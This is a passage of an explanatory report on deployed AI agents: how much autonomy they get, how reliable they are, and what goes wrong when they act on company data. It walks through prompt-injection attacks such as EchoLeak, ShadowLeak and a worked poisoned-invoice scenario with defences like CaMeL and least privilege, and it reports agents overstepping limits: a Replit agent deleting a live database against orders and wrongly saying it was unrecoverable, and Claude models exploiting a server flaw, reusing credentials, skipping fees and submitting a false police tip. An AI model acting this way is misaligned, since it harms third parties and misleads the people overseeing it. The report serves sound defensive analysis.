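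## How much do deployed agents do on their own, and how reliably?

Sellers of agents promise both autonomy and learning, but there is much more evidence about autonomy. This evidence covers what agents can do in tests, how much their users let them do, and what companies gain. An agent can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. The accounts agent might be able to process a month's invoices unaided while the clerk lets it handle only five at a time, and the company might save nothing because the clerk still checks every payment.

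### Short runs and fixed procedures

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that companies had already put to use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 such systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Of the survey responses, 86 described a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so the percentages have different bases:

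| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The agent runs fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 survey responses |
| The team uses a model as supplied, without further training | 70% | 14 of 20 case studies |
| Programmers set the overall sequence of tasks | 80% | 16 of 20 case studies |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
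| A program optimizes the agent's instructions | 9% | 53 survey responses |

Pan and colleagues found that 74% of teams used human evaluation. They describe these teams as depending primarily on it, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a model as a judge, so the 74% figure doesn't show how many teams relied mostly on human checks.

Many of these systems are closer to workflows than to agents as defined here. One that prepares insurance approval requests for doctors always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each stage but can't change the order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

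Other teams limited what the agent could do. An agent that investigates server failures, for instance, can read the company's systems and write a report, but an engineer has to make any repair. About half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who can catch mistakes before a customer sees them. Two-thirds of teams could accept a response time of minutes or longer, and those interviewed said their agents were still about ten times faster than people.

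The teams in the study rarely used the learning methods that have done well in experiments. Only one of the 20 had explored optimizing its agent's instructions automatically, as GEPA does. Teams avoided training the model's weights because they would have to repeat the work whenever the vendor released a new model. Switching models could itself break a working system, so one team kept an old model running alongside the new one.

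The sample has several biases. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and advertised the survey at events for agent developers, several of which were connected with Berkeley, where many of the researchers work. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. The study covers systems that reached at least a pilot, so it provides little evidence about projects that companies abandoned earlier. Even a random sample of 60 would leave a margin of error of about 12 percentage points around the 68%. Pan and colleagues advise against reading their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

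### How long people leave a coding agent alone

Programmers let agents do more on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code to measure how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic calls this stretch a turn, although it can contain many passes through the agent loop.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026, one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. That figure then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests is because new users, who doubled the user base in about six weeks, brought different work, and because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined tasks.

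Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time. Anthropic therefore also looked at how people supervise the agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

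Experienced users approve actions automatically more often, and they also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who approves each action in advance has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. That seems right, though people who dislike the agent probably stop using it long before their 750th session, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from those people dropping out.

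Anthropic's June 2026 update, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished. The agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

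How much work an agent did per prompt depended on the user as well as the model. Each prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, compared with 12 for experts. A bookkeeper who can state exactly which reconciliation rules a program must follow counts as an expert here, even with no programming experience. So a company may get more autonomous work from the same agent by giving it to someone who knows the job well.

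These records are more direct evidence than a survey, but they come from one company's product, and a model classified the decisions and levels of expertise. The June analysis also leaves out sessions that run without a user present. Anthropic says these sessions are a substantial share of activity, and they are presumably some of the most autonomous.

### What companies report gaining

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Its report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with revenues of $1 billion or more said their companies were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. "Scaling" is the stage after experiments and pilots. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

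Within any one function, agents were much less common. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling them in IT, the highest share for any function, and 5% in strategy and corporate finance. McKinsey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, but it relied on respondents to apply the definition. Vendors have been labeling simpler products as agents for several years, so some respondents may have counted chatbots.

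AI's reported effect on profits has changed less than its adoption. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their company's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same share as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant. Yet 80% of those who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive.

Agents can save employees time without raising a company's profit, because the saved time adds to profit only if the company puts it to use or spends less on wages. The savings also have to exceed the cost of running the agent, and about a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI. Some benefits may be hard to see in a company's total earnings. For example, nearly a third of respondents said their company had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the same thing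 with coding agents.

The earnings question covered all types of AI, so the answers can't be used to work out what agents alone earn. All the answers are respondents' own estimates, and 44% of those who rated their own productivity were top executives. Respondents' expectations have also proved unreliable. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their company's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% of those at companies using AI said it had contributed to a reduction. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the report's conclusion that companies should redesign their workflows around AI. The rise in adoption is compatible with Gartner's forecast that companies will cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, since a company can expand one project while it cancels several others.

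### What agents can finish unaided

In tests, agents can do far more than a typical 45-second turn suggests. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. METR has found steady exponential growth in these time horizons. Anthropic reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate. METR's test suite had only 14 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has since increased that number to 31 to measure newer models better.

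OpenAI has published figures on real work by its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of task:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
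| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Within seven months, the success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. An agent that completes almost half of its half-day tasks without help meets a fairly strong claim of autonomy. Conclusions from early 2026 that agents could not do such work are worth revisiting.

Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI's staff are also unusually skilled at directing agents and can spend a lot on them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users ran up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September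 that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer support agents at a simulated online shop for computer parts. GPT-5.2, the best model of December 2025, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. In one task, GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". It missed one from a customer who wanted a refund for something a child had bought without permission. The message never used the word "return", but it mentioned that the package had arrived, so the item would have to be sent back. These results are a year old, so newer models may well do better.

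### Right once and right every time

A company that leaves an agent alone needs it to succeed every time, and a single success rate doesn't show whether it will. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this reliability with 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They point out that models have trouble with such questions even as AI helps to solve famous problems in mathematics.

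The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The last column of the table shows what this probability would be if every answer were independent and equally likely to be correct. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it is 0.978 to the 16th power, or about 70%.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16 if errors were independent |
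|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Small differences between models on one try become large over 16 tries. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by less than seven points in the first column and by 29 in the second. But every model did much better than the calculation assuming independent tries predicts, because its mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

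The exam is harder for models than everyday use would be, because it includes only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, and the models had no tools. Misreading an image caused 73% of their wrong answers. People working without calculators tried a quarter of the questions and got 90.8% of those right on one try, but they weren't tested 16 times. The results still matter for an accounts agent, because it has to read thousands of scanned invoices, and reading most copies of the same layout correctly isn't enough.

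Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extend the idea to agents. They treat consistency as one part of reliability. The other parts are robustness (whether the agent still works when a tool fails or someone rephrases the request), predictability (whether its confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). For each task, they run the agent several times, take the share of successes p, and calculate:

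consistency = (2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two accounts agents each handle 80% of invoices correctly. One is always right about 80 suppliers and always wrong about the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The company can send those 20 suppliers' invoices to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. The other agent has an 80% chance of being right with every supplier, so its consistency is 0.36. It saves much less work, because a clerk has to check every invoice.

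Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably in that time, while reliability improved only a little. Their study appeared in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the models in the table above.

### How errors add up over a long task

In theory, agents are less reliable on longer tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent. The chance of completing n steps is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten steps, just under 50% for 69, and 37% for 100. With 99.9% success per step, the agent would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time. With 95%, it would almost never complete them.

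This calculation is popular with sceptics, and it would explain why so many companies stop their agents after ten steps. But it assumes that every mistake is final. Agents often notice that something has gone wrong and try again. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance that a step causes lasting damage falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r):

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps |
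|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% |
| Half | 95% | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten mistakes does as well over 100 steps as an agent that repairs none does over ten. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter as much as avoiding them, and a test that counts correct steps would not measure recovery. The 2026 paper *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that testers should examine everything an agent did during a task, not only the final result, and should measure recovery in agents that act on other systems or retain memory.

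Ritchie and colleagues describe an agent recovering from a failed search. A customer asked about graphics cards made by "Vortex Labs", but the shop's database spelled the name "VortexLabs". Several models searched for the name with a space, found nothing, and told the customer the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same empty result, but treated it as a possible error and searched by product name instead. In another task, the same model made up a customer's email address, and corrected itself when the search failed.

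In both cases the agent recovered because the database returned something unexpected. When Sonnet 4.5 listed tickets of normal priority and labelled some of them "high", no tool returned an error, and the mistake stayed in the answer. The accounts agent has the same weakness. It will probably get no result and try again if it looks up the wrong order number, but if it pays $6,000 on a $60 order, the bank accepts the payment and reports success. The agent can't undo the payment by itself. The value of r therefore depends on the tools and checks around the agent as well as on the model.

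Reliability also depends on the user. Anthropic's June analysis looked separately at sessions that had run into trouble, such as failed tests or a frustrated user. Among people who seemed to be novices at the task, 60% of these sessions ended in at least partial success, compared with about 80% for everyone else. When success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, the rates were only 4% for novices and 15% for experts.

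In a rough check against OpenAI's figures, the simple product underestimates success on long tasks, at least for the kind of work they cover. If agents made final mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would then become about 21% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the reported rate was 35%. In March, 23% would have become about 5%, but the reported rate was 13%. Recovery would explain the difference, as would a mixture of tasks, since an agent that is good at monitoring may do almost as well over eight hours as over four.

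### Unreliable agents or excessive caution?

Companies might limit what agents do on their own because agents are unreliable, or because people haven't yet adjusted to what agents can now do. Ritchie and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the ten-step limit Pan and colleagues found reflects limits in ability, since even the best model failed so many workplace tasks. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed largely agreed, saying they had deliberately given up some capability to keep their systems under control. In the survey, the most common top priority was technical performance, which includes reliability.

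Anthropic favours the second explanation and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". The length of the longest turns rose smoothly, without the jumps at each new release that would be expected if it depended only on the model. This suggests that people were gradually learning to trust models that could already do more. Among Anthropic's own employees, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

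Anthropic also compares METR's five-hour estimate with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns, but acknowledges that this is weaker evidence. The five hours are the time a person would need, and an agent might do the same work much faster. The estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, and few companies would let an agent pay invoices unsupervised if half of its runs failed, even if they knew exactly what it could do. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if people conclude that they should use it more freely.

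The two explanations probably apply to different kinds of work. Programmers can test an agent's code within minutes and discard it if it fails, so they soon learn how far to trust the agent and become less cautious with experience. The insurance team may wait weeks to learn that a request was wrong, when a patient's approval is late or the money is lost. It is reasonable for that team to limit the agent's autonomy while it doesn't know how reliable the agent is. More capable models alone won't remove the limit, because the team would still have trouble telling that they were better.

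But limits can become outdated. Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and OpenAI's success rates at least doubled between March and October 2026. A team that set a ten-step limit for a mid-2025 model and never retested it may now be losing useful work for no gain in safety.

A company can test which explanation applies to its agent. The accounts department could have the agent propose payments for 1,000 invoices without making them, while a clerk decides on the same invoices without seeing the proposals. If the agent makes 40 mistakes, the clerk's supervision is worth its cost. If it makes none, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would make no mistakes in 1,000 invoices only about 5% of the time. The company could then let the agent pay small, matched invoices unsupervised and keep the clerk for large ones, where even one mistake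 in 1,000 might be too many.

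## What can go wrong when an agent acts on company data?

A trial on 1,000 past invoices would show how often the accounts agent makes ordinary mistakes. It wouldn't show how the agent handles an invoice that a criminal has designed to mislead it, because past invoices probably include none. It would probably also miss a mistake that erases the payment records but happens only once in 50,000 invoices.

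Serious harm has four main causes. Someone may plant instructions in material the agent reads. The agent may have more access than its work requires. It may destroy something by mistake, or get around a restriction to finish a task. One incident can involve several of these causes, but each calls for a different defence.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is text in a document, email or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the user supplies the text. In the indirect form, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, an attacker puts it in outside material that the model processes during a task. The indirect form matters more to most companies because the attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to get the agent to read a document.

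The weakness arises because the company's instructions, the clerk's request and the invoice all reach the model in a single context. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give less authority to retrieved text. But the training doesn't always work, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one succeeds. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. A model also can't ignore every request in a document, since a legitimate invoice may ask the customer to quote a reference number with the payment.

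In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents data theft, because the attacker's text has to instruct the agent to read private data and send it out. But an agent that can make payments or delete files can do other damage even if it can't send data out.

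Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents, had all three. In 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak, which let an outsider steal confidential data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee clicked on nothing. The attack got past several protections, including a filter built to catch prompt injections, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025). Aim Labs had reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, and Microsoft had fixed it by June.

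*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. The flaw is therefore good evidence that a widely sold product was vulnerable, but not that any company lost data.

Willison (2026) described a similar flaw in the chatbot Claude, which can read web pages and has stored memories of its user's past conversations. Anthropic had limited which web addresses Claude could open, using ordinary code that the model can't override, but Ayush Paul found a loophole. A rule enforced by code is more dependable than an instruction to the model, but it blocks only what its writers anticipated.

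### How often do attacks succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, a competition in which 464 participants tried about 272,000 attacks against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, its final message also passed a check for signs of the attack. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails, and the agent marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary.

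About 3.2% of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for agents that call tools, 3.1% for those that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and that link could be due to chance.

These rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks that have one turn to work. But a real attacker can send many documents. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 would succeed about 63% of the time. In practice, the chance depends heavily on the task, since attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of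 37 scenarios.

Results for a single model can differ just as much across settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

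Newer models resist attacks much better. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 tests of browser agents, according to The Decoder. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. However, a perfect result in 129 tests would still be fairly likely if the true rate of successful attacks were 1%. A perfect result can also mean that the test is out of date. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model with no added defence resisted all the selected attacks from an existing benchmark, but 17.5% of newly constructed attacks succeeded.

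### One poisoned invoice

Suppose a criminal steals an email with the details of a real $5,000 order for hinges, then sends the company an invoice in the supplier's name. The file includes a false notice that the supplier has changed banks, placed where a person is unlikely to look. The accounts agent uses the clerk's login, which can edit supplier records.

| Turn | What the agent does | Why nothing stops it |
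|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoice, including the false notice | Reading invoices is its job |
| 2 | Looks up the order and finds that the totals agree | The order is genuine |
| 3 | Replaces the supplier's bank account in the company's records | The login allows it, and no rule covers supplier records |
| 4 | Pays $5,000 | The amount matches the order and is below the $10,000 limit |
| 5 | Reports that it has paid the invoice, without mentioning the bank account | The clerk sees an ordinary message |

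A good current model would probably ignore the notice or point it out to the clerk. If it didn't, the company could also send the criminal its payments for later, genuine hinge invoices until the supplier complained.

The prompt injection could lead to theft only because the agent had permissions it didn't need. Matching and paying invoices doesn't require changing bank details, but the agent could change them because the company had given it the clerk's login, which is often the quickest way to set up an agent. A clerk has some knowledge of what is normal and might phone a supplier that suddenly changed banks.

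An attack called ShadowLeak used broad access in a similar way. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes how researchers sent a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent an email that caused the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and send it to an outside address. The attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left through the agent's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of the theft on its computers.

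The main defence is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. The accounts agent would have its own login, which would only let it read invoices and orders and pay accounts already on file. The agent could then not act on the false notice at turn 3, and the $5,000 would go to the real supplier. The restriction would also limit the damage from ordinary mistakes. But staff would have to update the records when a supplier really does change banks, and review the agent's permissions whenever its job changes.

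Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs, but an attacker can still exploit that access. An agent that answers questions about contracts has to read them, and if it can also email customers, a document with malicious instructions planted in it might get the agent to email a contract to the wrong person. The company could have one agent read contracts and another send email, but then the contract agent couldn't send its own answers.

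### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A more ambitious defence prevents outside text from choosing the agent's actions. The best-known design is CaMeL, which *ToolFence* (2026) describes and compares with other defences. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model with access to the tools sees the user's request but no outside documents, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the documents and extracts the values the program needs.
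3. A restricted interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks whether the value may go into a particular tool call.

For the poisoned invoice, the program might extract the order number and total, compare the total with the order, and pay if they match. The false notice couldn't add a step that edits the bank account. But it could cause the second model to extract the wrong total, so the company would still need its rule that payments must match orders.

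This protection would have made the agent less useful on invoice 7731, where it looked up old payments only because the two totals disagreed. With CaMeL, a model writes the program before the invoice is read, so the program would include that check only if the model had included a step for mismatched totals. CaMeL therefore makes an agent more like a workflow, except that a model writes the fixed sequence instead of a programmer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, and that 33 need extra computation.

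*CapLite* (2026) measured the trade-off on agents that use small language models, comparing its own defence with CaMeL and three others. An agent with no defence used about 28,000 tokens per task.

| Defence | Tokens per task | Successful attacks | Tasks completed while under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapLite | 17,100 | 0 | 29.0% |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 20 | About the same as CapLite |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 214 | 34.9% |
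| IPIGuard | 60,500 | 435 | 35.7% |
| Progent | 63,400 | 676 | 40.6% |

CaMeL failed 20 times in 13,935 attempts, or about one in 700. The agents that completed more tasks also let more attacks through. The low completion rates are partly due to the small models, so a company using a stronger model shouldn't expect the same figures.

CaMeL's results depend heavily on the task. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), it reduced data leaks to zero while the agent completed nine of ten tasks, but the tasks were to summarize web pages, for which the agent could plan every step in advance. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL let through 2.5% of the new attacks, and the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses another model to find and remove suspicious instructions, 7.5% of the attacks got through and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. All four percentages would fit a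 test of just 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor.

A company could reasonably choose strict separation for routine invoices and send anything unusual to a clerk. It might prefer a filter for open-ended research and accept that some attacks will get through, as long as the agent has no access to secrets or payments.

Products with several agents also need separation between the agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an agent that reads a poisoned database entry and passes the text to a second agent that sends email. Even if CaMeL protects each agent, the second one receives the text as part of its user's request and may treat it as trusted.

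### Destructive mistakes

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The model may specify the wrong file, table or customer, and the software will carry out the operation if the agent's login allows it. Deletions can be especially damaging because one command may remove years of records before anyone can react.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which contained records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by returning the database to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

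Lemkin's order to stop was text in the agent's context, so whether the agent obeyed it depended on the model. If Lemkin had been able to withdraw the agent's write access, the database would have rejected the command whatever the model produced. Test copies also protect the real data without relying on the model, because the agent can experiment freely on a copy and a person or a program can apply the finished change to the real data.

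Newer models make fewer destructive mistakes in tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's notes on an Anthropic system card, gives a failure rate of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in one test and 0.8% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. In a harder test, where the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. These tests deliberately create dangerous situations, so the rates in everyday work should be much lower.

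The main defence is a backup that the agent can't alter. Backups barely affect what an agent can do, so they reduce its usefulness less than most other protections. But they restore only what existed when somebody made the copy. If the company copies its payment records at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes them at 4 p.m., the clerks have to re-enter everything recorded in those 14 hours. A backup also can't bring back a $5,000 payment or a confidential file that has reached a competitor, so actions like these need a control that works before they happen.

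### Working around a restriction

To finish a task, an agent sometimes takes steps its users never wanted. Training may contribute if it rewards a model for completing tasks but doesn't penalize it for ignoring limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes several such cases on real websites and servers. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, it exploited a software flaw and ran commands on the university's server. Claude Mythos 5 used access credentials from a local government's property map to query the server behind it. In another case, it obtained data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude gets around an obstacle when it should stop.

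The best-known case fits this explanation less well. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip, writing as someone who might have seen a person near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, among other things, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The model therefore didn't break an explicit rule, but did something that the people who wrote its instructions hadn't foreseen.

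The measured harm was small. The police confirmed in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police site's spam handling stopped it, not a control at Anthropic. Anthropic says all the cases it has found in these categories had minimal real-world impact and, as far as it knows, none involved customer data. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in early October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families.

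Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also moved some evaluations offline, began moving its internal agents to more tightly contained systems, and started changing its training, though it acknowledges that training alone isn't yet enough. In tests, its new blocking tool stopped every case in the report, but this is weaker evidence that it would stop new ones. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure and said it underscored the need for independent verification.

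More serious incidents have happened in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for generally available models were off. A company's accounts agent works under very different conditions, so this rate doesn't carry over to it.

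The main defence is a boundary outside the model, such as a list of websites and operations that the agent may use, with everything else blocked. This is safer than a list of forbidden actions, because anything the list's author forgets is blocked rather than allowed. But the agent also stops more often. An accounts agent limited to the company's database couldn't visit a new supplier's website to check an address, and a research agent with the same restriction would be nearly useless.

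### Approvals and logs

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions. This can work well for a few important decisions, but people become less attentive when they have to approve almost everything, a problem called approval fatigue. If a clerk reviews 100 payments a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, the clerk will see about one fraud a month. Many people would soon click "approve" without reading. Experienced users of Claude Code, for instance, often turn on automatic approval. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* treats people's willingness to intervene as an open question.

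The usual solution is to ask for approval less often, and only for riskier actions. The accounts agent could need approval only for a payment over $10,000, a deletion, or any change to a supplier's bank details. If five suppliers change banks each month, the clerk has time to phone each one on the number already in the records. Payments to those suppliers would wait until the call, a delay worth accepting to catch the poisoned invoice.

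The approval screen also has to show the right information. At turn 5 of the poisoned run, the agent's summary left out the changed bank account, and an attacker could try to make an approval request equally misleading. The harness should therefore display the exact tool call, along with the old and new account numbers from the company's own records. Even then, somebody has to know in advance which actions need approval, and nobody at Anthropic had listed submitting a police form as one of them.

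A program can check actions that people don't review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This scales far better than asking a clerk about every step, but it will miss some bad actions and interrupt some harmless ones. If false alarms become frequent, the person receiving them can develop the same fatigue.

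Logs record what an agent did, so they can help a company find a fraudulent payment and reverse the change to the supplier's account before the next one, but they can't prevent the first. Keeping logs reduces the agent's usefulness by almost nothing, though they may contain confidential data that needs protecting. Dziemian and colleagues point out that logs are often too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

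Software can narrow the search. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the four serious incidents already known and no others as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it left out a set of transcripts. An accounts department could start with a much simpler check, such as a daily list of every bank account that changed and the invoice the agent was reading at the time.

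### Why incident reports don't give a rate

To estimate how often agents cause harm, researchers would need to know how many actions agents take and how many of those are harmful. No one has the total across all companies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, by Rijo (2026), points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

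Where reports do include a total, the rate depends on what they count. The UK test had nine affected runs out of 43. Anthropic's first review of its own cybersecurity tests found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 47,000. In most of those runs, Claude may never have had a working internet connection. According to Hugobowne's notes, Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long task can contain 100 of them. If the attempts were spread evenly, a rate just under 0.01% per completion would affect nearly 1% of such tasks.

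The number of incidents is uncertain. A company may not notice a theft that leaves no trace on its computers, and it may not publish the thefts it does find. Anthropic has published more than most companies, so its models could appear in more reports without being more dangerous. An increase in reports could also mean that agents are doing more work or that people are searching more carefully.

A company is better placed to assess its own agent, because its logs record the total number of actions. Each month it could check a random sample of 500 actions against the original invoices and bank records. It could also check every deletion and every change to a supplier's account separately, because a random sample would probably miss them.

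## What further risks arise when an agent keeps changing after it was tested?

Suppose the company tests the accounts agent on 1,000 past invoices in January, then lets it pay small invoices unsupervised. By June, the agent has saved 200 notes and rewritten its own instructions 20 times. The model's weights are the same, but the agent tested in January had different instructions and none of those notes.

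### The argument that tests expire

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that learning during use undermines safety testing. The argument has three premises:

1. A safety test describes the system as it was during the test.
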